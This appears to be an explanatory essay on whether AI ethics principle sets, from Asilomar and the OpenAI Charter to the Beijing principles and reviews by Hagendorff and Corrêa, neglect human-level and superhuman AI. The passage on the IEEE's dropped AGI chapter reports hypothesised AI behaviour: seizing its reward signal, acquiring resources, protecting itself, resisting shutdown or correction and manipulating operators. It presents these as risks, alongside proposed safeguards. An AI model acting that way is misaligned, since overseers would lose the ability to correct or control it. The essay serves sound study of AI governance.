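# The criticism that AI ethics principles cover narrow systems and neglect human-level and superhuman AI

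## What are AI principles, and what counts as narrow or advanced AI?

Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published hundreds of documents that list the values AI should respect. Critics object that the drafters were thinking of the AI of their day, such as software that scores loan applicants, and neglected the dangers of AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Wen Zheng, for example, argues that the frameworks of UNESCO and Britain's Turing Institute are adequate for today's statistical models but offer no protection against what may follow them.

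### What a principle set is and who writes one

A principle set is a published list of values or rules for building and using AI. Google and the software company SAP each issued one in 2018, and a committee of the British House of Lords, an international federation of trade unions and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life have also issued them. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) reviewed 200 of these documents from 37 countries and classed 98% as soft law, meaning guidance that states norms but creates no legal duty. Only 4.5% contained anything legally binding (a document could count in both categories). Even among the documents issued by governments, which unlike companies can pass laws, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules.

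An earlier and smaller review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted 84 documents by author and audience. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, while universities and international bodies had written fewer. Twenty-seven documents addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, and 13 named no audience. These differences matter to the criticism because a telephone company writing rules for its own engineers has little reason to discuss machines nobody has built. A government or a UN agency has more reason to do so. Both reviews also lean heavily towards North America and Europe, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute partly to the languages their team could read, so "most principle sets" means most of those that reviewers could find and understand.

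Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 64.5% date from 2017 to 2019 and 30.5% from 2018 alone. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, describes a sharp fall in interest after that peak and attributes it to disenchantment as well as saturation. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the sample, since the larger of the two inventories it was drawn from opened in April 2019.

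Corrêa and colleagues give two likely reasons for this timing: the spread of deep learning (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) beyond the laboratory after 2012, and a run of scandals. In 2016 an investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, found that it wrongly labelled black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned through the Cambridge Analytica affair that political advertisers had profiled people from personal data without their consent. These cases closely match the principles of fairness (COMPAS), safety (the car) and privacy (the profiling), and each involved software doing a single job.

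A less flattering explanation, put forward by critics, is that the industry's own principle sets are virtue signalling meant to delay regulation. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls this view "difficult to dismiss". Lawmakers have a reason to hold off regulating a company that has publicly promised to behave well.

### The values they share

Jobin and colleagues found no value common to all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. The table shows what each might mean for a bank that uses software to score loan applications.

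| Value | Documents (of 84) | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Tell applicants that software scores them, and give anyone it rejects the main reasons |
| Fairness | 68 | Check whether equally creditworthy applicants from different ethnic groups get different scores, and correct any gap |
| Safety ("non-maleficence" in the review) | 60 | Test the software on past loans before using it, and protect it from tampering |
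| Accountability ("responsibility" in the review) | 60 | Name a manager who answers for wrong refusals and can reverse them |
| Privacy | 47 | Score people on financial records they agreed to share, and leave their private messages alone |

Sets of AI principles often use the same terms with different meanings. Corrêa and colleagues compare two accounts of fairness. A policy paper from the Internet Society, a non-profit, ties fairness to AI that gives everyone economic opportunities, while a set of principles from New Zealand defines it as AI that does not unjustly harm people. A bank that rejects every applicant without a credit history might meet the New Zealand definition, because it applies the same rule to everyone, but fail to meet the Internet Society's.

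The template for these lists came from medicine. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, stressed the doctor's paternal duty to do good and avoid harm. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study in the United States. Principlism grew out of this history. It starts from four general principles, then specifies and balances them case by case. The four are respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice.

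In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) found that all 47 principles in six prominent sets of AI principles fit under the four medical headings plus a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The EU expert group, the 52-member panel behind the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, settled on almost the same list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Headings as broad as "do good" and "do no harm" would cover nearly any principle, so the match is less impressive than it sounds.

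With such broad wording, "prevent harm" applies to a superhuman machine as literally as it does to a loan-scoring system, so critics can hardly complain that the principle excludes advanced AI. They have to argue that nobody has worked out what it requires of advanced AI. Mittelstadt notes that medicine does this kind of work through ethics committees, licensing schemes and professional boards that judge hard cases and punish negligence, and finds no comparable institutions among AI developers.

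### Narrow, general-purpose, human-level, superhuman

Two different measures run through the vocabulary of AI: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them.

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as scoring loans or recognising speech. Narrow systems can be highly skilled. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building machines that match or exceed people in every area, notes that AI already outplays every human at Go, chess and poker. A Go program still cannot do unrelated tasks, such as reading a loan application.

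A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, whether or not it does all of them as well as people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, applies the term to language models and image generators. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. AlphaFold 3 is far from humanlike, so general-purpose is a much lower standard than human-level. The report also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same idea of general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars as narrow, which would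 make the Uber crash an accident involving narrow AI.

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, exceeds the best people across most intellectual tasks. Advanced AI covers both. These definitions concern what a system can do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes AGI from "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. It also gives an argument, separate from the definitions, for why many writers treat human-level and superhuman AI together: a machine as intelligent as people could develop machines more intelligent than people, and those could quickly improve themselves further.

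### Why today's models fit neither label

Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, is hard to classify as either "narrow" or "human-level" AI. It is plainly not narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the writer Ethan Mollick asked it to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

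An uneven profile of abilities is now usually called "jagged." Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at the end of 2025, describe systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Newer models can do far more but are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities.

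In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round they ran with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the leading models averaged 65% on the marking scheme. They give several reasons why ordinary benchmarks make AI look more capable. Test-makers often calibrate benchmarks against older AI rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

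Whether such a model is "human-level" depends on which humans it is compared with and on which tasks. Epoch's standard is that of one specialised employer, and many capable people would presumably also fall short of it. *Keep the Future Human* compares general-purpose systems with typical people and finds parity across a wide variety of tasks.

Chatbots are neither narrow nor human-level, which complicates the criticism that AI principles cover narrow systems and neglect human-level ones. If a set of principles deals carefully with chatbots, a defender can correctly say that it goes beyond narrow AI, and a critic can correctly say that it still ignores human-level AI. Zheng's essay runs into the same difficulty. Zheng holds that the existing principles are fine for systems like ChatGPT, but warns in the introduction that they cannot constrain even today's AI.

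A model can be dangerous without crossing any line of overall ability, though the two-box picture suggests otherwise. One that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not it can also plan a research project to a professional standard. It is more useful to ask what a given principle assumes, such as that a system's uses are known in advance. The bank in the table knows the one job its software does, so it can test for that job beforehand. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything customers will ask of it, and this was true well before anyone called a model almost AGI. Mussgnug wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of work in AI still went into task-specific systems. A set of principles written in 2018 may serve those systems perfectly well.

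### Near-term, long-term, and two research communities

Writers on AI often call concerns about present systems near-term and concerns about advanced AI long-term. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, would drop these labels because many experts expect advanced AI within the decade. The labels roughly match two research communities. AI ethics studies harms such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy. AI safety concentrates on AI capable enough to rival humanity for control, and on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Outsiders can easily miss the split. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that until months earlier he had thought the two names meant more or less the same thing.

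Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophical writing on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the separation is less complete than it appears from that figure. Still, fairness, accountability and transparency, the main themes of the principle sets, are also the core vocabulary of AI ethics. Principles written in that vocabulary would probably address biased loan scoring more fully than the risk of an AI system that people cannot shut down.

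## What do the best-known principle sets say about advanced AI?

Several of the best-known principle sets cover advanced AI. Between 2016 and 2019, a campaigning non-profit, an AI company, a group of Chinese research institutes and the IEEE, the largest professional body for engineers, all wrote about it. They mostly call for research, planning or care, and rarely say who has to provide it.

### The Asilomar principles

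The most quotable clauses are in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew up the 23 principles around a conference in January 2017. The last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues":

- **Capability caution (19).** Because experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
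- **Importance (20).** Advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- **Risks (21).** The risks of AI, above all catastrophic and existential ones, require "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
- **Recursive self-improvement (22).** AI that improves or copies itself in ways that could rapidly raise its quality or numbers "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
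- **Common good (23).** Developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity instead of one state or organisation.

The 23 principles use "should" almost everywhere. "Must" appears in only three, which cover risks, self-improvement, and people's liberty when AI processes their personal data. The strongest language therefore applies mainly to advanced AI. But the clauses on risks and self-improvement don't identify who has to act, what counts as strict or who would check, so a laboratory could run a single safety test on a self-improving system and call that a strict measure.

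Some of the earlier principles also apply to more than narrow systems. Under principle 10, the goals of "highly autonomous" systems should stay in line with human values, and under principle 16, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI. Principles 10, 16 and 22 come closest to addressing the problem of losing control, but no principle requires operators to keep the ability to switch a system off.

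According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a list, revised it after surveying the participants and let small groups rewrite it at the conference. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. A vote at an ordinary AI conference might have gone differently, because people who worried about advanced AI were well represented at Asilomar. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) reported that all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels there, and that colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also attended.

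### What the "Risks" principle committed anyone to

Researchers who accepted the wording still disagreed about what it required. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six AI researchers and philosophers about principle 21, and none rejected it. Bart Selman of Cornell called it "a very reasonable principle". He was certain the risk was not zero, and thought part of the field should take it seriously even if such systems were far off or never came.

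Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the clause but was uneasy that it seemed to presuppose a significant probability that AI would threaten human existence. He expected superhuman skill at specific tasks to arrive long before superhuman general AI, and to cause serious problems of its own. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on how freely it acts and what it can affect. He compared the trading firm Knight Capital's automated system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes, with Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which was much more intelligent but had hurt nobody.

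Weld's forecast has held up for games such as Go. It is a weaker objection to the Asilomar list than it sounds, because most of the list already applies to narrow systems. For example, Weld wanted more discussion of machine learning that can explain itself, and the list already includes a principle (number 7) that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. His point about autonomy is harder to answer. If freedom to act matters more than intelligence, a clause that applies only to superintelligence leaves out systems it should cover, such as an automated trader or a moderately clever program that can act freely across a computer network.

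The capability-caution clause bothered Weld as well. He told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it as a scientist, but that it hinted at an imminent danger and distracted from nearer ones, such as job losses and terrorists who misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view of the clause. He argued that AI safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case, and that they will still be in a very good position if they are wrong. This argument does not account for the attention that preparation could take from nearer dangers, which was Weld's worry.

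Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, focused on the word "commensurate" in principle 21. Expected impact is usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of one in a hundred million. If it killed eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80 deaths, which would hardly justify a worldwide programme. But if the toll includes everyone who might have lived in later centuries, it grows almost without limit. Two people who accept principle 21 could therefore differ by a factor of millions over how much effort it requires.

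Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, thought the formula was mistaken. He argued that effort should depend on how much good it can do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more attention than a larger one that they can't. He proposed a replacement stating explicitly that machines of human-level ability or beyond, "if mishandled", pose "enormous global accident risks". It seems unlikely that 90% of the conference would have agreed to that, since such a high threshold favours wording that people can interpret in their own way.

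### The OpenAI Charter and the Beijing principles

The Asilomar principles address the whole field, while OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes promises about OpenAI's own conduct. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than human-level AI in one respect, because the systems have to outperform people, not just match them. It is lower in another, because it leaves out everything that nobody pays for.

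The Charter's commitment about advanced AI is the most concrete in these texts. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But the Charter names no outside judge to decide whether a rival is value-aligned, and it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough. Under the two commitments, it would keep competing until a project it trusted was close to building AGI.

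OpenAI's Charter does not cover privacy or biased decisions. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and counted four ethical topics in the Charter and twelve in the Asilomar list. The Charter is almost the reverse of the documents that critics complain about, with much about AGI and very little about the systems of 2018.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). In the last of the 15 principles, "Long-term Planning", the drafters encourage ongoing study of the dangers that augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence might pose. (Augmented intelligence usually means software that assists people, so it is odd to list it with the other two.) They add that "strategic designs should be considered" to keep AI beneficial in the future. The principle is milder than the Asilomar clause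 on self-improving systems, because a company could build a superintelligence without breaching it as long as someone, not necessarily the company, was studying the risks.

Another clause in the Beijing AI Principles, "Adaptation and Moderation", may matter more. It calls for revising AI principles, policies and regulations as the technology develops, and for governance that matches the technology's current state. The list was evidently expected to go out of date. This partly answers the criticism that the principles are written for narrow systems, provided that somebody revises them.

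The endorsements are also unusual. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Hagendorff, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology also backed the principles. So large companies and a government ministry found the mention of superintelligence acceptable.

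### The IEEE's missing chapter

The first draft of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) covered advanced AI more fully than any of the other texts. One of its eight chapters, written by a committee, contained seven pages of problems and recommendations on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The final version omitted this material.

The committee mainly argued that mistakes become more dangerous as systems become more capable. A system with a badly specified goal may try to seize control of its reward signal. A sufficiently capable system is likely to acquire resources and protect itself, whatever its goal, unless its designers explicitly discourage this.

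The committee also thought that safety would be hard to add late. It compared the problem with the C programming language, whose designers chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text. That choice left programs open to buffer overflows, which are still among the most common and damaging weaknesses in software. An AI laboratory that chooses its methods without thinking about safety might likewise get stuck with them.

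Under the recommendations, developers should build systems that operators can shut down and modify, or that at least do not resist such attempts. Review boards should follow a project from its start and agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Sealed test environments and tripwires should serve only as backups for a system that would be safe without them. A system that would manipulate its operators if these restrictions were removed does not count as safe by design.

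In December 2016, this chapter worked out what "prevent harm" requires of advanced AI, in more detail than most principle sets offer on any topic. That is a problem for critics who hold that nobody had done so. But few of its recommendations would be much use to a bank with loan-scoring software, which supports the critics' other point that general headings such as safety don't supply this content by themselves.

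The committee drew heavily on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom Roytburg and Miller trace the field of AI safety. It ended its text with Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should serve all humanity and "widely shared ethical ideals". Principle 23 of the Asilomar list, from the following month, states this norm in almost the same words, so the two texts are poor evidence that two groups arrived at the same concern independently.

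The IEEE's second draft, in 2017, was more guarded in tone. In its *Executive Summary*, the title of the chapter refers to "Alleged" AGI, and the claim that misbehaviour grows more dangerous with capability is now qualified by "according to some theories". The summary still contains a stark warning that some designs for AGI-level systems probably cannot be aligned with human interests at all. It groups the subject under "Future Technology Concerns", together with autonomous weapons, mixed reality and affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotion).

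The first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, has eleven chapters, none of them on AGI. In the acknowledgements, the organisers thank the AGI committee for its work and explain that they could not include its chapter "for timing reasons". They give the same reason for omitting the chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality. All three chapters could still appear later, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications, once they had passed review.

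Timing alone may explain the omission. Still, of the four "Future Technology Concerns", only affective computing survived and the other three were dropped together, which looks less like chance. In 2017 the IEEE had announced that committees would vote on each recommendation for the final edition under consensus-based rules. A chapter about a technology whose possibility was disputed may have taken longer to agree on. Lack of space was not the reason, since Hagendorff counted about 108,000 words in the 2019 edition and 41,000 in the 2016 draft.

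The technical standards that the IEEE wanted its principles to inspire had a similar omission. The eleven standards projects listed in the IEEE summary of 2017 covered subjects such as transparency, data privacy, bias and fail-safe design, and none had AGI in its title. The Millennium Project, a think tank on global futures, later complained in a submission to the United Nations that the standards of the ISO, the international standards body, and a forthcoming IEEE standard "just look at ANI", meaning artificial narrow intelligence. The complaint came from a voting member of the IEEE group that was writing the standard.

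### The OECD, Google, the Partnership on AI, Montréal and UNESCO

The 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed also include Google's 2018 principles and the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two more are the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and the Montréal Declaration, a code of ethics from the Université de Montréal. According to Hagendorff, none of the 21 discusses "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats".

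That is not true of all 21 documents. The sample includes the Asilomar list, which has a clause on existential risks, and the IEEE's 2016 draft, which has a chapter on AGI. Hagendorff generally counted an issue only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, but he made an exception for short texts that consist entirely of brief mentions. The Asilomar list, at 646 words, is one of these. The word "malevolent" might make the claim partly true, since the IEEE committee feared badly specified goals and did not discuss malevolent machines.

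Such an error weakens Hagendorff's evidence about the other documents, though it gives no reason to think that Google's 882-word document discusses superintelligence. His comparison is more useful on what these texts do cover. He lists the OECD, Google, Partnership on AI and Montréal documents as discussing safety or cybersecurity, and the OECD and Google documents as also discussing human oversight, control or auditing. The Montréal Declaration is the only one of the 21 documents in which he found anything on democratic control of AI and political deliberation about it. All these topics could apply to advanced AI, but only because, like "prevent harm", they are worded broadly.

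The Obama administration's 2016 report on the future of AI, also in the sample, is another exception to the verdict. It considers general AI and concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. A government can mention advanced AI in order to set it aside, so a mention does not always count in a document's favour.

UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, too late to be included in Hagendorff's review of AI ethics guidelines. Zheng questions how well the recommendation would protect people from stronger AI systems, and a text could mention superintelligence often without providing that protection.

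Hagendorff suggests that most guidelines omit AGI because people with computer science backgrounds wrote them, and "real" experts generally regard strong AI as "rather absurd". The Asilomar list fits this explanation badly. According to the Future of Life Institute, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed it, and the supporters it interviewed included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

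### Who wrote about advanced AI

The table sets the texts side by side, with Hagendorff's word counts.

| Text | Author | Words | Treatment of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, draft (2016) | IEEE, a professional body | 40,915 | A chapter with recommendations |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | 646 | Five clauses |
| Charter (2018) | OpenAI | 441 | Most of the text |
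| Beijing principles (2019) | Research institutes, universities and an industry league | 766 | One clause |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition (2019) | IEEE | 108,092 | No chapter |
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments | 3,249 | None found by Hagendorff |
| Google's principles (2018) | A company | 882 | None found by Hagendorff |
| Partnership on AI tenets (2018) | An industry association | 1,481 | None found by Hagendorff |
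| Montréal Declaration (2018) | A university | 4,754 | None found by Hagendorff |

Whether a set of principles deals with advanced AI has more to do with its author's purpose than with its length. Length explains very little, since three of the shortest texts deal with the subject and the longest has no chapter on it. OpenAI set out to build AGI, the Future of Life Institute works on extreme risks, and the IEEE chapter came from a committee created to write about advanced AI. A company writing rules for its own products, or governments negotiating a common text, had nobody whose specific job was to raise the subject.

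The Beijing principles fit this pattern less well, because a broad coalition with commercial members endorsed them. Those members may have accepted the clause because it calls for research and "strategic designs" in general and commits no particular signatory to anything, whereas a sentence about AGI in Google's own principles would have read as a promise about Google's work.

Passages on advanced AI also seem to have been easier to include in a draft than to keep unchanged in the final text. The IEEE dropped its chapter between the 2017 draft and the 2019 edition, and the EU expert group toned down its passage on long-term risks before publishing its guidelines in 2019.

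## How often do principle sets mention advanced AI?

Reviews of AI ethics principles are best read as showing that a minority of documents mentioned advanced AI and hardly any were mainly about it. Several research teams have done such reviews, the biggest covering 200 documents. Their answers range from "none" to "most", largely because they counted different things. Clauses on superintelligence are more common in the texts in the previous section, which are among the best known of their kind.

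### How many mention it at all?

The most direct method is to search for relevant terms, as Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) did in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* for 27 sets of principles from universities, non-profits, governments and companies. They chose keywords for ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence. They then added related terms using word2vec, which scores how similarly two words are used, and stopped at the first suggested term that clearly meant something else. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's terms even once.

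Even under this very generous rule, Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of the 27 sets of principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence, so at most 13 did. SAP's principles, for example, discuss fairness, privacy and safety extensively but do not seem to mention either.

A keyword search can also miss relevant clauses. Zeng and colleagues quote guidelines from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence that require an AI to follow the same rules as the society's human members to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". They also quote IBM's view that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". Both passages are about what machines might become, but neither contains "AGI" or "superintelligence".

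Zeng and colleagues recommended that future principles include long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence. A year later, Yi Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing principles, which end with a clause called "Long-term Planning". The review probably influenced this clause, and therefore what later reviewers found.

Hagendorff makes the much stronger claim that "none" of his 21 documents mention the subject, but at least five (24%) do: the Asilomar list, the IEEE's 2016 draft, the OpenAI Charter, the Beijing principles and the Obama administration's report.

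Hagendorff's results table helps explain the mistake. It has rows for 22 topics, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers, but no row for AGI, so its entry for the OpenAI Charter omits the Charter's main subject. His "none" appears only in the text, and readers can't check it document by document as they can his figures for privacy or fairness.

Later reviews repeated the claim. Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of discussion of long-term risks among the points from Hagendorff that motivated their study. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) repeats that the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed do not discuss AGI. These mentions are not independent evidence for the claim, because both rely on Hagendorff's reading of 21 documents.

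### Hagendorff's change of mind

Hagendorff's opinion of the gap changed between the two versions of his review. In the 2019 preprint, he called the absence of AGI and existential threats "the most striking aspect" of what the guidelines left out. In the 2020 journal version, which covers 22 guidelines, he saw no good reason for some omissions, such as political abuse and AI's hidden social and ecological costs. He wrote that others "can be justified", including AGI and machine consciousness, "since those technologies are purely speculative".

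He immediately qualified this, writing that significant parts of the AI community think AGI and its dangers are likely, so one could argue that guidelines should discuss AGI when they consider whether to prohibit certain lines of research.

Both sides can therefore quote Hagendorff, though he dropped the preprint's strongest phrase, which helps critics, within about a year. Defenders who cite the journal article rely on his judgement about what was speculative in early 2020, which does not settle whether that was a good reason for silence. He still states in the article that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, although the exceptions are in its sample too. He also warns that the choice of documents affects which topics seem to be missing. For instance, he left out anything not in English, as well as guidelines on robots, so topics specific to robots were bound to be scarce.

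### How many are mainly about the long term?

Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 documents into three classes according to the kind of problem that motivated each one, rather than searching them for particular subjects.

| Class | Examples of problems | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Discrimination by algorithms, opaque decisions, privacy, legal accountability | 47% | About 94 |
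| Short-term and long-term | Interference in democratic processes, autonomous weapons, existential risks, environmental sustainability, job losses, outdated education | 52% | About 103 |
| Long-term | Sentient AI, AGI with the wrong goals, superintelligence, existential risks | 2% | 3 |

The document counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Elsewhere in the paper, Corrêa and colleagues give the long-term share as 1.5%, which is exactly three of the 200 documents. Splitting the remaining 197 into 94 and 103 matches the other two shares, as would 93 and 104. Academic institutions account for 66% of the long-term class and non-profits for 33%, which also fits a total of three. No government or company wrote a document in this class.

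The mixed class is the largest, but it doesn't measure attention to advanced AI. Of the six example problems, only existential risks have much to do with it. A labour ministry document that predicts job losses and recommends new school curricula could fall in this class without mentioning AGI. The Asilomar list would also belong there, because it combines principles for present systems with five on longer-term issues. From these figures alone, the number of documents that treat advanced AI as a serious concern could be from three to about 106, or 1.5% to 53%. Counting passing mentions could raise the upper limit, because a mainly short-term document may still contain a sentence on superintelligence.

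Corrêa and colleagues cite the 1.5% as a sign of "seemingly low attention" to long-term impacts. They suggest that people in AI may consider such problems unreal or less urgent than others, or may not have heard of issues such as corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it). Any of these might be true, but the 1.5% counts only documents concerned mainly with the long term and leaves out the 103 or so that combined long-term problems with present ones. A general code of AI ethics that dealt only with superintelligence would have been odd in 2018, so one would expect a tiny share even if drafters took the subject seriously.

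The coding is another weakness. Ten researchers divided up the documents for a first pass, but a single team member then classified all 200, consulting the others only in uncertain cases. This made the standard consistent, but nobody tested whether a second person, working independently, would have sorted the documents the same way. The boundary between short-term and mixed is hard to draw for subjects such as job losses, which some people in 2018 saw as a present problem and others as a future one. A different coder might have classified dozens of documents differently. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories are open to interpretation.

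Company and government documents do differ in how they were classed. Companies wrote 33% of the documents in the short-term class and governments wrote 28% of those in the mixed class. Each group wrote about 48 of the 200 documents, so about two thirds of company documents kept to short-term problems, while about three fifths of government documents combined short-term and long-term ones. Governments may have been looking further ahead, but an interest in employment and schools, for which they are responsible, would produce the same pattern.

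### Why most reviews have no category for it

Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents includes the Asilomar list, the OpenAI Charter and two editions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Two reviewers independently coded the texts and grouped the results into eleven values, none of which concerns advanced AI. Rarity alone can't explain this absence, because solidarity is one of the eleven and appears in only six documents.

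A likelier reason is that the reviewers sorted the texts by value. Advanced AI is a kind of system, not a value, so a clause about it has to go under whichever value it invokes. Jobin and colleagues grouped terms including safety, precaution and, more unusually, "non-subversion" under "non-maleficence". "Non-subversion" is the title of a clause in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, the Asilomar list. According to the clause, the power that comes from controlling "highly advanced AI systems" should improve the civic processes a healthy society depends on, not subvert them. If the term came from there, a clause about very advanced AI was counted under preventing harm, together with clauses about hacking and physical injury.

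Reviews that used other headings have the same gap. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary, Fjeld and colleagues (2020) found eight main themes in 36 documents, and advanced AI was not one of them. The closest theme, human control of technology, appears in 69% of the documents, or about 25. That total doesn't distinguish between narrow and advanced systems, because a bank that lets a manager overrule its loan software would satisfy the theme, and so would a laboratory that could shut down a superhuman machine.

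Corrêa and colleagues' list of 17 principles includes "Human-Centeredness/Alignment", but a high count for this category would not be evidence of concern about AGI. They describe it as a catch-all, which drafters often fill with familiar values such as privacy and freedom. In AI safety, by contrast, alignment usually means making sure that an AI's goals match what people want, and the term is closely associated with advanced AI.

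Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, used the database that Zeng and colleagues had started, which by then held over 100 documents, to identify ten themes that recur across cultures. The themes include "long-term responsibility" but not AGI and superintelligence, which had been a separate topic in 2018. Younas derived the themes by interpreting the database's keywords and does not say how many documents express each, so the list can't show whether mentions of advanced AI became more or less common.

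Younas also argues that the picture of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal. In many religious and philosophical traditions, the arrival of a powerful being is a moral test or a renewal instead of a catastrophe. If drafters rely on such traditions, a reviewer who looks only for existential risk will miss some of what they wrote about advanced AI. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, wanted principles that consider "both human and future AI as cognitive living systems", which concerns advanced AI but isn't a warning. Cultures don't divide neatly on this, though, since the Beijing principles refer directly to the risks of superintelligence.

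### Principles and the tools for applying them

Tidjon and Khomh compared 100 sets of principles from 29 countries with 121 materials for putting principles into practice, including 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws, 16 assessment methods and 10 courses. They concluded that most principles "cover broad aspects of AGI", while the materials do not discuss AGI or its consequences for humanity.

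No count supports Tidjon and Khomh's statement about the principles, and the statement is hard to reconcile with what Zeng and colleagues found. Tidjon and Khomh grouped the principles under 33 keywords, such as fairness, human oversight and controllability, but the keywords don't include AGI or superintelligence. They may have meant that values such as safety are broad enough to apply to AGI. This is true of almost any principle set, but it isn't evidence that the drafters had AGI in mind.

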